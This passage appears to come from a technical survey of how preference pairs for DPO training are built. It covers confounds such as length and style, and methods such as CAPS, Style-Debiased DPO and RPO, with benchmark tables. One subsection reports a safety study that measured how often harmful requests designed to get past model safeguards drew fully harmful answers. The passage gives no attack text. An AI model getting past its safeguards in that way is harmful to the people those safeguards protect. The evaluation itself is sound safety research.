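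Very unlikely rejected answers may also do some harm. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected answer can come to dominate the update, because the logarithm of a probability changes faster as the probability approaches zero. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* describes a related "squeezing effect", in which DPO lowers the probability of every output except the model's most confident one. If that output is a hallucination, training could entrench it. SCOPE's runs with high $\alpha$ show no sign of serious damage, since their scores settled near those of fine-tuning.

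### Choosing the difficulty for a new task

Setting $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.6 is a reasonable starting point for summaries and table descriptions, but there is little reason to expect the same range to suit other tasks. Duong and colleagues tested 2023 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, mostly on short outputs. $\alpha$ controls the share of tokens that come from the model that can't see the input, not the number of errors. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a 20-token sentence contains about ten such tokens, and some will be words like "of" that both models would have chosen. A 500-token answer would contain about 250, and its later parts might drift off the subject completely.

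Other measures of difficulty can't be converted into $\alpha$ or into each other. Razin and colleagues measure it with the model's internal vectors, and Pang and colleagues use differences in ratings. Their advice also conflicts with some of the evidence on invented answers, since HaluCheck did worse when its developers removed the most convincing falsehoods. That may be because HaluCheck learned to judge answers, which takes practice on hard cases. Training a judge and a writer on the same pairs at several levels of difficulty would help test this explanation, but nobody in these studies has done so.

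Tuning the difficulty also requires a way to measure success. Duong and colleagues chose $\alpha$ with an automatic score, although they didn't trust similar software to pick out unfaithful answers. These choices are compatible because an average over many answers can be informative even when individual scores are wrong. A developer with no usable score for a new task would have to read outputs from several training runs to choose $\alpha$.

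The likelihood of the chosen answers can give an early warning during those runs, but it can't replace the reading. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and the tokens that gained most were lowercase "yes" and versions with a leading space.

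## When the two answers differ in more than the flaw

Suppose a developer wants a model to cite its sources and builds a pair in which only the chosen answer has citations. The chosen answer also comes from a stronger model and is longer and tidier. The label marks which answer is better but not why, so training can lower the loss by making the model cite more, write more, add headings or copy the stronger model's phrasing. It will probably do some of each.

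Differences other than the flaw are confounds. Sampled pairs have them too, but if one model writes both answers to the same prompt, neither the chosen nor the rejected side has a fixed style of its own. In constructed pairs, each side often comes from a separate procedure, so any difference between the procedures correlates with the label throughout the dataset.

| Difference | How construction brings it in | What the model can learn instead |
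|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Only one side's writer gets the documents, the correct answer or the citation request | To sound well informed |
| Generator | A strong model writes the chosen answers and a weak one the rejected answers | The strong model's turns of phrase |
| Template | One side follows a fixed layout | The layout |
| Length | Instructions, edits or omissions make one side longer | To write more, or less |
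| Closing formula | Only one side ends with a set phrase such as "Answer: C" | To end with that phrase, or to avoid it |

### Why DPO learns the extra differences

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse a simplified model that scores answers by adding up weighted features. Some features, such as accuracy, matter to quality, and others, such as length, don't. At the start of training, DPO changes the weights in proportion to the average difference between the two sides:

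$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2} \, \mathbb{E} \big[ \phi(x, y_w) - \phi(x, y_l) \big],$$

where $\phi$ is the list of features. Suppose that every chosen answer has citations and no rejected answer does, a difference of 1. Suppose also that 80% of the chosen answers use bullet points, compared with 20% of the rejected ones, a difference of 0.6. The first updates then push the model towards bullet points 60% as hard as towards citations.

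A feature can also gain weight when its average difference between the two answers is zero. If the length gap is correlated with the gap in citation quality across pairs, some of the weight meant for citations goes to length. Collecting more pairs in the same way removes neither effect, because the new pairs would repeat the same patterns.

Moya and colleagues tested a language model on invented hotel choices, where price, distance and rating determined the better hotel. In the training data, irrelevant details such as lobby size and number of employees were also correlated with the better hotel. After DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar data, 74% when the irrelevant details no longer predicted the better hotel, and 64% when they predicted the worse hotel.

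Adding ties to the training data left the model's accuracy at 92% on similar data and raised it to 83% and 87% on the other two tests. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in irrelevant features, with one marked at random as chosen. The experiment is artificial, and its designers knew exactly which details were irrelevant, something people rarely know about real answers.

In a follow-up paper titled *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) point out that a tie does nothing if the model already rates its two answers equally. They chose the ties whose answers the model rated most differently and got a similar benefit from fewer ties.

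The problem also occurs outside DPO. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* describes reward models that achieve high scores by favouring wordiness and an agreeable tone.

### A different generator for each side

Using a strong model for the chosen answers and a weak one for the rejected answers is cheap, because it needs no judge. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how far style then gives away the label. If a share $p_c$ of the chosen answers and a share $p_r$ of the rejected answers have some feature, a guess based on that feature alone is right with probability

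$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \, \lvert p_c - p_r \rvert.$$

If 80% of the answers on one side and 20% on the other have bullet points, guessing the side from bullet points alone is right 80% of the time. A feature can also be about equally common on both sides overall but still predict the label within each subject, for example if the strong model uses more bold text than the weaker one in mathematics and less in coding.

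Curci and colleagues kept the prompts from a public preference dataset but replaced the answers, which had come from many models and been labeled by a model judge. Qwen3-4B wrote the new chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the new rejected ones. DPO on the original data raised the average benchmark score of six small open models by 2.2 points, while DPO on the new pairs lowered it by 0.4.

The chosen answer was longer in 82% of the new pairs, compared with 55% of the original ones, but length doesn't fully explain the smaller gains from the new data. Two pairs of Olmo 2 models wrote answers with almost no length gap, yet four models trained on those answers gained an average of only about 0.5 points from one pair and 1.0 from the other, compared with 2.5 from the original data. On mathematics questions, a simple classifier using only 11 formatting features could still distinguish chosen from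 rejected answers. It scored 0.83 for one Olmo 2 pair and 1.00 for another pair of generators, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

The original dataset may also have had better labels, because they came from a judge that compared the answers, not from the assumption that the larger model's answer was better. Curci and colleagues therefore tested more generators without a judge. Mixing the models from their earlier experiments improved on the average single pair by 0.2 to 0.4 points for three of four trained models. A pool of nine models, ranked by benchmark scores, improved on the average single pair by 0.4 to 1.2 points for three of the four. No generator in the first mixture appeared on both the chosen and rejected sides, but the three middle-ranked models in the second did, which weakens the link between style and label. The second pool also contained new models, so comparing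 the mixtures doesn't isolate the effect of this overlap.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found a much larger effect in safety training. They trained six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts and then sent each one 100 harmful requests designed to get past its safeguards. The percentages are averages over the six models:

| Source of the pairs | Requests that got a fully harmful answer |
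|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer chosen, the model's own rejected | 54% |
| Best and worst answers from 11 models, picked by a reward model | 22% |
| Best and worst of the model's own answers, picked by a reward model | 14% |

Most of the gap between the first and last rows may come from the labels, because nobody checked that GPT-4o's answer was the safer one. The last two rows use the same labelling method, and all six models were safer when trained only on their own answers. With GPT-4o's answers on the chosen side, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, which suggests the model had found an easy way to tell chosen answers from rejected ones.

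### How CAPS selects pairs by criterion

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, try to find pairs whose difference in quality matches one stated criterion. (They are a different team from the one behind the safety study.) Their method, CAPS, starts with a criterion such as "cite primary sources":

1. A model writes questions for which the criterion might matter.
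2. Several models answer each question, giving 20 answers in all.
3. One judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 on the criterion. A second judge scores its overall quality without seeing the criterion.
4. CAPS puts answers with a criterion score above 7 in one group and those below 7 in another. It keeps the question only if the first group also has better overall scores.
5. It pairs answers from the two groups, filters the pairs and ranks them.

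Like START, CAPS samples its rejected answers, and the pairing determines the flaw. Both judges are DeepSeek-V3.2 with different prompts, and CAPS takes the median of three scores from each.

The test in step 4 removes questions where the criterion makes no difference. Citing primary sources doesn't improve a poem, for instance, so the second judge would score the two groups about equally. CAPS divides the difference between the groups' average overall scores by the typical spread within a group, and keeps questions where the result is between 0.5 and 2. Above 2, the difference may be too obvious to teach much, such as when one group is in the wrong language.

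A pair can still differ mainly in something else, so CAPS also calculates an attribution ratio. If $\Delta_A$ is the gap between the two answers on the criterion and $\Delta_B$ is the gap in overall quality, the ratio is

$$\text{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}.$$

One legal pair concerns a painter whose unregistered studio can't repay a loan. Both answers correctly conclude that he must pay, but the rejected one relies on a rule for registered companies. The criterion judge scores them 9 and 5, and the other judge scores them 9 and 7. The gaps are 4 and 2, so the ratio is 1. A pair with gaps of 2 and 5 would have a ratio of 0.4, which is below the cut-off of 0.6, so CAPS would drop it.

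The ratio compares the sizes of two gaps, so it cannot show that one caused the other. Suppose an answer scores 4 points higher on citations, and its clearer writing earns it 2 more points overall. The ratio is 1 even if the citations had no effect on the overall score.

The cut-off also removes very little. Scores are whole numbers, so an answer that meets the criterion scores at least 8 and one that violates it scores at most 6, making the criterion gap at least 2. CAPS also limits the overall gap to between 1 and 5, so only pairs with a criterion gap of 2 and an overall gap of 4 or 5 fall below 0.6. CAPS then ranks the remaining pairs by the product of the ratio and $\Delta_B$, and this product equals the smaller of the two gaps. A pair with a criterion gap of 5 and an overall gap of 5 therefore ranks above one with a criterion gap of 8 and an overall gap of 1, although the second pair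 looks more like a difference in the criterion alone.

### What the CAPS comparisons found

Wang and colleagues compared ways of choosing pairs from the same pool of answers. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, and tested it on IFBench, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions, and PLawBench, a set of Chinese legal tasks. The last three rows remove parts of CAPS one after another:

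| Pairs used for training | IFBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.67 | 41.29 |
| Random pairs | 29.67 | 33.39 |
| Overall judge only | 31.67 | 42.49 |
| Criterion judge only | 31.00 | 44.10 |
| Full CAPS | 35.00 | 47.89 |
| No ranking by ratio | 33.00 | 46.95 |
| No ratio at all | 31.33 | 46.65 |
| No ratio and no test of the question | 28.67 | 46.21 |

Full CAPS performed best on both. Random pairs noticeably hurt performance on the legal tasks, probably because a fluent legal answer can be based on the wrong rule, and random labels will often mark that answer as preferred.

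The ratio and the question test mattered more for instruction following than for law. Without them, the model lost about two-thirds of its gain on IFBench but only a quarter on PLawBench. The IFBench scores differ in steps of a third of a point, which implies 300 prompts and a standard error of nearly 3 points. Each model was also trained only once, so the smaller IFBench differences could be due to chance.

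In a separate test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on answers from two stronger models, without rejected answers. The resulting model scored 23 to 24 on IFBench, below the untrained model, so copying stronger models doesn't seem to explain the CAPS gain. All of these tests measure only performance on general tasks, so we can't tell from them whether the model learned the criterion or a confound. The checking also took about 5.4 million judge calls for roughly 2,000 medical pairs, with an estimated total cost of $1,600 to $1,900.

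### Reversing the pairs that differ only in style

CAPS is meant to select pairs whose answers differ in the intended way. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) instead keeps pairs with an unwanted difference and uses them to cancel the effect of that difference.

They first further pretrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on text about 265 stories and articles. They then built pairs with a written reference answer as the chosen side and the model's own answer as the rejected side. They assumed the model's answer would usually be wrong, but it was correct about two-thirds of the time. In one pair, both answers say that a lonely survivor finds the Chrysler Building's grandeur hollow, and they differ mainly in length, with 116 words in the rejected answer and 76 in the chosen one. On such a pair, plain DPO teaches the model to avoid a correct answer because of its style.

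GPT-5 mini, acting as a judge, scores the factual accuracy of each rejected answer from 0 to 1. For the stories, the judge also sees the source text, because an answer about a character's motives can be right even if it gives different reasons from the reference. Pairs whose rejected answer scores below 0.5 have a real factual difference and keep their labels. The other pairs differ only in style, so the method reverses their labels, making the model's own correct answer the preferred one.

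With $z$ as the DPO margin from before, the loss for one pair is

$$\begin{cases} -\log \sigma(z) & \text{if the rejected answer is wrong,}\\ -w \log \sigma(-z) & \text{if it is right,} \end{cases} \qquad w = \frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong. Suppose that two pairs in five have a wrong rejected answer, so that $w = 2/3$. If every pair has the same difference in style, the two ordinary pairs push the model's style one way with a total force of 2, and the three reversed pairs push it back with a force of $3 \times 2/3 = 2$. The style effects cancel, leaving the factual difference. Dropping the style-only pairs wouldn't achieve this, because the other pairs would still push towards the reference answers' style.

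The reversed pairs are a kind of tie, since both answers are right, but the judge finds them in the existing data, so nobody has to write them. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair.

### Style-Debiased DPO against plain DPO

Yamamoto and Kawahara tested the model from memory on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the stories. These are the accuracy percentages from one run of each method at the same learning rate:

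| Training | Best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining only | – | 56.2 |
| Plain DPO | 56.0 | 54.6 |
| Plain DPO, style-only pairs dropped | 56.1 | 55.6 |
| SamPO | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| Style-Debiased DPO | 59.2 | 58.0 |

SamPO corrects for length by counting the same number of tokens from each answer. It helped a little, so length explains part of plain DPO's failure.

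Style-Debiased DPO's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. Its best scores in three runs ranged from 56.6 to 59.9, and its average at the end of training was 56.8, barely above the model before DPO. The other methods had only one run each.

The results were much stronger on AToKE, a test of facts that change over time, such as which football club a player belonged to in a given year. These are the overall accuracy percentages:

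| Model | Rejected answers that were wrong | Before DPO | Plain DPO | Style-Debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 88.5 | 73.8 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 84.4 | 48.5 | 89.0 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 73% | 68.4 | 67.3 | 91.6 |

Plain DPO did the most harm where most rejected answers were correct, which is good evidence that penalising correct answers is dangerous. It is weaker evidence for reversing those pairs, because Yamamoto and Kawahara don't report what happens on AToKE if a developer drops them instead. The test questions also concern facts from the training data and use the same templates, so the scores measure recall of training material.

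The method also changed the style of the responses. On the story questions, the average response grew from 28 words to 200 at the best point in training and 382 at the end. By then, 14% of responses reached the length limit, usually because they repeated a sentence. The longer responses often recalled details of the story before giving an answer, so some of the gain may come from teaching the model a more useful style.

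The fixed ending of the reference answers caused a worse failure in early runs. Every reference answer ended with "Answer:", a choice and the hidden stop token. Reversing most of the pairs made this ending less likely, so the model repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Leaving the stop token out of the likelihoods prevented most of this repetition.

### Checks for a new dataset

KnowPO and SelfCite both did much better when the two answers were matched in length, but matching lengths isn't always enough. In one of their safety datasets, Wang and colleagues matched the average lengths of the two sides, and the rate of harmful answers fell only from 51% to 49%. Removing stray formatting gave 60%, and keeping only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%. With 100 test requests, none of these results is clearly different from the original 51%. Matching lengths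 within each pair is safer than matching averages, because chosen answers with the same average length as the rejected ones can still be longer on one subject and shorter on another.

The safety results and the experiments of Curci and colleagues also support using one generator and one format for both sides. One generator isn't enough if its prompts for the two sides are very different, so the prompts should be as alike as the flaw allows, as they were in RLCD. Another approach is to have a model revise an answer as little as possible and pair the original with the revision. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), such pairs improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct more than three comparable datasets did. But training on very similar answers can lower the likelihood of both, so this approach needs the precautions against displacement.

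A developer can also train a simple classifier to pick out the chosen answer from surface features alone, such as length, bullet points, bold text and closing words. The features should exclude the intended flaw, such as missing citation markers in citation pairs. All answers to one prompt should be in either the training set or the test set, not split between them. If the classifier does much better than chance on the test set, a model trained on the pairs can use the same surface features as a shortcut.

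The evidence for this check is only correlational. In Wang and colleagues' safety experiments, whose classifier wasn't limited to surface features, models trained on almost perfectly separable pairs tended to be unsafe. Moderately separable pairs gave the safest results, perhaps because inseparable pairs have unreliable labels. Neither team used a classifier to repair a dataset and then showed that the trained model improved, and no one has established a score above which a dataset is unsafe to use. A score near chance also rules out only the features on the developer's list.

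The last check is to test the trained model on flaws made by another method. This requires a training run, but it can expose a shortcut the developer never thought of. There is good evidence that testing on the same kind of data hides the problem. The hotel model did well on familiar data but much worse when the irrelevant details suggested the wrong answer, and HaluCheck did worse than the untrained model when trained on one collection of false answers and tested on another. The most revealing test reverses the suspected confound. For a model trained to prefer cited answers, each test pair would contain a short, plain answer with good citations and a long, tidy one with none.

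## Constructed errors compared with the model's own errors

A model that needs training against false claims already makes some of its own, which a developer can collect as sampled negatives. Whether constructed negatives are worth making instead depends on five things:

| | Constructed negative | Sampled negative |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of the label | High, if the flaw really got in | Only as good as the answer key or judge |
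| Cost | Writing and checking, mostly once | Several answers per prompt and a verdict on each |
| Rare flaws | As many examples as the developer wants | As many as the model happens to produce |
| Match to real errors | Unknown until tested | Exact at the time of sampling |
| Ageing | Becomes too easy as the model improves | Shows errors the model may have stopped making |

Sampling looks better on the match to real errors and construction on most of the rest, but experiments complicate nearly every row.

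### The case for sampling

Two papers from 2024 developed the case for sampling. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared training methods on small artificial problems and public preference datasets, focusing on two ingredients. With on-policy sampling, the model writes new answers during training and a reward model scores them. With a "negative gradient", the loss lowers the probability of particular answers. Reinforcement learning usually has both, DPO on a fixed set of pairs has only the negative gradient, and supervised fine-tuning has neither.

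Either ingredient generally beat plain imitation, and combining them helped more than using one alone. How much they help depends on how often the model already gives the best answers. Imitation can be enough if those answers are common. If they are rare, on-policy sampling can move the model toward them in stages, because each round makes somewhat better answers more common and the next round samples from those.

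Tajwar and colleagues explain this through two measures of the distance between the model $\pi$ and a target $p$ that favours good answers:

$$\text{forward} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p} \left[ \log \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)} \right], \qquad \text{reverse} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi} \left[ \log \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)} \right].$$

Imitation minimises the forward distance, which is large when the model gives any good answer too little probability, so the model must spread its probability over all of them. The reverse distance is large when the model often writes answers that have low probability under the target. The model can reduce it by concentrating on a few good answers, which is faster. Reinforcement learning and some contrastive losses work this way.

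Part of this result also supports constructed negatives, since a fixed set of pairs with built-in flaws supplies a negative gradient. But the public datasets contain ordinary model answers, so the paper doesn't show how well training on deliberately flawed answers would work.

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's own wrong answers help in training it on mathematics, where software can easily check a final answer. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on new problems and solutions written by GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Training a model on its own correct solutions worked about as well as doubling the number of problems and solutions from the larger models. Adding its wrong solutions, in the right form, worked about as well as having eight times the original number.

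The eightfold figure translates into a much smaller reduction in errors. With imitation, the error rate fell as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K (school word problems) and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH (competition problems), where $D$ is the number of training problems, so eight times the data cuts errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

The form of the pairs also mattered. When Setlur and colleagues paired a correct solution with a wrong one from the model, standard DPO hardly improved as the number of problems grew. To get the gain, they had to cut the wrong solution off at its "first pit", the first step from which the model's own continuations usually end in a wrong answer. For example, if six in ten continuations succeed after step three but almost none succeed after step four, the rejected answer ends with step four.

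The model's own errors became useful only after the researchers had located them. A developer who constructs an error already knows where it is, but may have put it where the model would never make one.

### Pairs of weak answers

In 2025 it became clear that a rejected answer needs neither a planned flaw nor the trained model as its author. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, took a public preference dataset and removed every answer from a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B or stronger. The remaining chosen answers were too weak to be worth imitating. These are average scores on eight benchmarks:

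| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Imitating the chosen answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Imitation made both models worse, but DPO on the same data made them slightly better. Geng and colleagues conclude that a model can learn from the difference between two answers (the delta) even when it can already write a better answer than either.

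They then applied this to Tülu 3, an open training recipe in which GPT-4o scores answers from strong models. Their version used no judge and took every chosen answer from a 3-billion-parameter model and every rejected answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model matched Tülu 3 on a suite of 11 benchmarks. As long as the chosen answers were not much worse than the trained model's own, the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers mattered most.

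This weakens the argument that training needs the model's own mistakes, but the finding has limits. Curci and colleagues later found such pairs much less useful than ordinary judged ones. The benchmarks also measure general ability. A weaker model's answers are worse in many ways at once, so they offer little control over a specific flaw such as a missing citation. Geng and colleagues suggest "targeted corruptions" of existing data as a future source of pairs.

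One of their experiments does use a deliberate difference, the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B normally wrote 5.9 per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, but DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. When both answers had three, the number barely changed, at 6.1. The three-versus-two pairs favored more headings without setting a limit. Chuang and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem with citation length.

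### Where the model's own answers work better

Later comparisons suggest that the best source of preference pairs depends on the task and on the model's starting quality. In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), pairs sampled from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct beat pairs from other models by 5.7 points in mathematics and 7.0 in coding, but lost by 2.9 points in creative writing and 3.3 in personal recommendations. The experiment didn't include questions about supplied documents, which may behave more like mathematics because their answers can be checked. The paper proposes mixing the two sources.

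*InCo-DPO* (2025) compares training a model on its own preference pairs with training it on pairs from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. The larger model's pairs gave clearly better results for a version of Mistral-7B that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, because the larger model's answers were so much better. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, which had already been trained further, did better with their own pairs. A developer with a weak model may therefore gain more from good chosen answers than from rejected answers that contain the model's own mistakes.

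*P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that read images, makes the stronger claim that DPO learns almost nothing from a chosen answer that the reference model would hardly ever give. It argues that because the implicit reward, $\beta \rho(y_w)$, has the reference probability in its denominator, the reward becomes huge and the gradient vanishes as that probability approaches zero. But the trained model starts out identical to the reference model, so the reward starts at zero however unlikely the answer is. The gradient fades only after training has made the answer much more likely. Off-policy answers can cause problems, but a vanishing gradient isn't the reason at the start of training.

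### Whether built-in errors resemble real ones

Constructed errors may be a poor substitute for a model's own, even when they imitate them closely. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach three small models to notice and correct their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. (The PA-RAG paper is by a different Wu.) They inserted false steps into a fifth of the worked solutions and followed each with an admission of the mistake and the correct step. The models learned to produce the admission and the correction, but not the false step.

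The false steps copied errors that the researchers had seen models make, such as a dropped carry. To test the copies, they took 100 flawed multiplication solutions from each model and generated 10,000 false steps for the point where each solution first went wrong. The model's exact error appeared at least once in 95% to 99% of cases. Yet the trained models recognised the inserted errors much more often than real ones, which came from a copy of the model trained only on clean solutions:

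| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised | Real errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-1B, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Wu and colleagues explain that a model's own errors depend on their context. A model probably drops a carry in sums where it rates the wrong digit as likely, and it then misses the error for the same reason. Inserted errors, by contrast, occur in easy and hard sums alike.

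The result doesn't carry over directly to preference pairs. DPO would lower the probability of the false step rather than train the model to notice it, and the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The overlap test also covered only multiplication, while the largest drop was in Sudoku. Still, the result shows that a developer who constructs errors needs to know which questions provoke a model's typical mistakes, as well as what those mistakes are.

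### Labels, cost and rare flaws

Answers sampled from a model have to be judged, which is expensive in some fields. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba trains a model to answer medical questions. When experts compared two answers for correctness, they saw no significant difference in up to half of the pairs, so much of their time produced no preference. Software was cheaper but unreliable. An automated judge built on Qwen3-4B, with access to retrieved evidence, caught only 35% of the incorrect medical statements, and 44% of the statements it flagged as incorrect were actually correct.

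The labels on constructed pairs weren't certain either. Xu and colleagues report 92% accuracy for pairs based on user behaviour and 83% for purely synthetic pairs. These figures describe the quality of the pairs, not the performance of a model trained on them. The counts suggest about 100 pairs of each kind, so the 9-point gap is only borderline evidence of a real difference. Xu and colleagues also don't identify the judge.

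The user-based pairs are also partly constructed. A user clicks "like" or "dislike" on a single answer, so the developer has to supply the other one. A model may rewrite a liked answer to remove its strengths, or a disliked answer to fix its weaknesses. Different versions of the model may also answer the question again. The comparison is therefore between pairs with one real user reaction and pairs with none.

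User reactions also introduce answer length as a confound. In all 64 pairs that started from a "like", the preferred answer appears to have been longer, averaging 650 against 400 for the rejected answer. Xu and colleagues balanced the lengths when they sampled pairs for training.

Outside medicine, GPT-4o's scoring for Tülu 3 cost around $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or about four cents a prompt. The much more careful selection in CAPS cost 80 to 95 cents per pair. Constructing answers saves most of this money only if the developer can skip the checking, and the 83% figure suggests that skipping it has drawbacks.

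Constructing errors has the clearest advantage when the flaw is rare. If a model invents a source in one answer out of 200, a developer needs about 200,000 answers to collect 1,000 examples, and a judge that can find them. When the flaw is common, constructing it saves little work. Song and colleagues, for example, found enough redundant citations in their model's own answers that they didn't need to construct any.

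### Collecting real conflicts in RPO

A known answer to each question can replace the judge. *RPO* uses this to collect failures in handling retrieved documents, which KnowPO partly fabricates. The researchers have Llama-2-7B answer each question twice, once from memory and once with documents from a search system, and keep the question only if exactly one answer is right. This leaves two cases:

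- **Retrieval rescued the model.** The answer from memory was wrong, the answer with documents was right, and the documents contain the correct answer. The answer with documents becomes the chosen side.
- **Retrieval misled the model.** The answer from memory was right and the answer with documents was wrong. The answer from memory becomes the chosen side.

They fine-tune the model on these questions, then repeat the collection with the fine-tuned model and use the new pairs for preference training. By then the model may handle some of the old conflicts correctly and fail on others.

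The loss adds a term to DPO for the retrieved documents $D$:

$$-\log \sigma \left( \beta \, [\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)] \pm \frac{\beta}{|D|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(D \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(D \mid x)} \right).$$

Here $x$ is the question alone, $|D|$ is the length of the documents, and both answers' log ratios are computed with the documents in the prompt. The sign is positive if the answer with documents was right and negative if the answer from memory was right. Training therefore makes useful documents more likely given the question and misleading ones less likely, which teaches the model to tell them apart.

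*RPO* also argues against using fabricated answers, because an answer the model is very unlikely to give under the training prompt may start too far below the other answer in likelihood for training to reverse their order. Suppose that, given the documents, the log-likelihood is −5 for the wrong answer and −20 for the right one. If the limit on drift lets training move each by at most 5, they end at −10 and −15, and the model still prefers the wrong answer.

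RPO only partly avoids this problem. Its answers from memory also come from a prompt without documents, but the loss scores them as if the prompt had included documents. The rejected answer is an error the model made under the training prompt if the retrieved documents led it to a wrong answer. But when the documents corrected a wrong answer from memory, the rejected answer is one the model gave only because it had no documents. KnowPO makes its ignorance pairs in this second way.

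The accuracy percentages for Llama-2-7B are as follows. The last column uses PopQA questions for which every retrieved document was wrong:

| Training | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Wrong documents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 22.0 | 52.5 | 18.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 51.3 | 36.0 | 54.3 | 19.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 53.6 | 43.5 | 51.7 | 19.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then RPO | 55.8 | 45.3 | 57.6 | 23.5 |

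DPO and RPO used the same kind of pairs, so the difference between their scores measures the effect of the added term. The paper has no run with fabricated pairs, so it doesn't show whether real failures work better than fabricated ones. It does show that selecting the questions helps on PopQA and TriviaQA, where fine-tuning on all questions instead of only the conflicts scored 4.4 and 5.5 points lower. On Natural Questions, the source of the training questions, fine-tuning on all questions scored 2.2 points higher.

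### Direct comparisons

Few experiments directly compare constructed errors with the model's own. HaluCheck did better with invented answers than with ordinary failed ones, but its test used answers invented in the same style. LongFaith mostly beat SeaLong, whose rejected answers are sampled, but the two datasets also differ in many other ways.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* that synthetic negatives can be as good as real ones. They trained Llama-2-7B to write book reviews like a particular Amazon customer, with the customer's own review as the chosen answer. The "real" negatives were other customers' reviews. The "synthetic" ones were ordinary language model outputs with no deliberate flaws, so they are sampled negatives rather than constructed ones.

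The results were also mixed. Plain DPO did worse when the rejected texts were the model's outputs instead of other customers' reviews. Its score on ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with the customer's actual review, fell from 0.360 to 0.332. Jin and colleagues' own method searches a pool of candidates for the pair with the most useful difference. With model outputs, its ROUGE-1 score rose from 0.375 to 0.386, but its score on METEOR, a similar measure that also allows for synonyms, fell from 0.344 to 0.299. The method chooses pairs by their ROUGE score, so METEOR may be the fairer measure. The experiment provides some evidence about whose writing to reject when teaching style, but very little about false claims.

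### How soon pairs go out of date

A rejected answer sampled from the model contains an error the model made at the time of sampling. Once training has removed that error, the pair has little further effect, so continuing to train on it mostly wastes effort. But new errors go uncorrected unless someone samples the model again.

Some constructed pairs become outdated in the same way because they depend on what the model memorized in training. For example, KnowPO's pair about the 2024 election doesn't create a conflict for a newer model whose training data already covers Harris. A pair that moves a citation to the wrong document doesn't depend on memorized facts and should stay useful longer, though it may be too easy for a model that has learned to cite well.

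Evidence is mixed on how often to refresh the data. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), DPO with fresh samples improved steadily from round to round and beat DPO on off-policy pairs, while existing methods could get worse with more rounds. The paper also proves that a hybrid method, which designs its sampling before training starts, can converge in two rounds, so advance planning can replace some resampling. Jin and colleagues regenerated their pairs after every pass through the data and saw no clear advantage over a fixed set. Style may be a simpler target than factual accuracy, or their model may have changed little between passes.

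Continuous sampling also needs a judge throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes a common compromise of generating one batch from the current model before training starts or resumes and mixing it with existing pairs.

### Constructing first and sampling later

A developer can also start training on constructed pairs and continue with the model's own answers. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) notes that researchers seldom use the reverse order, probably because ending on off-policy pairs brings back the mismatch between the training data and the model's own output, which sampling should remove. Xu and colleagues use a similar sequence to train Alibaba's reward model, which guides later reinforcement learning. They use stronger models such as Gemini 3 Pro to find logical flaws and produce synthetic pairs. They train the reward model on these in bulk, then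 on pairs that experts have judged.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *REFO*, automate the whole sequence for faithfulness to documents. Each of five rounds uses 1,000 questions with passages from a public search dataset and has two stages:

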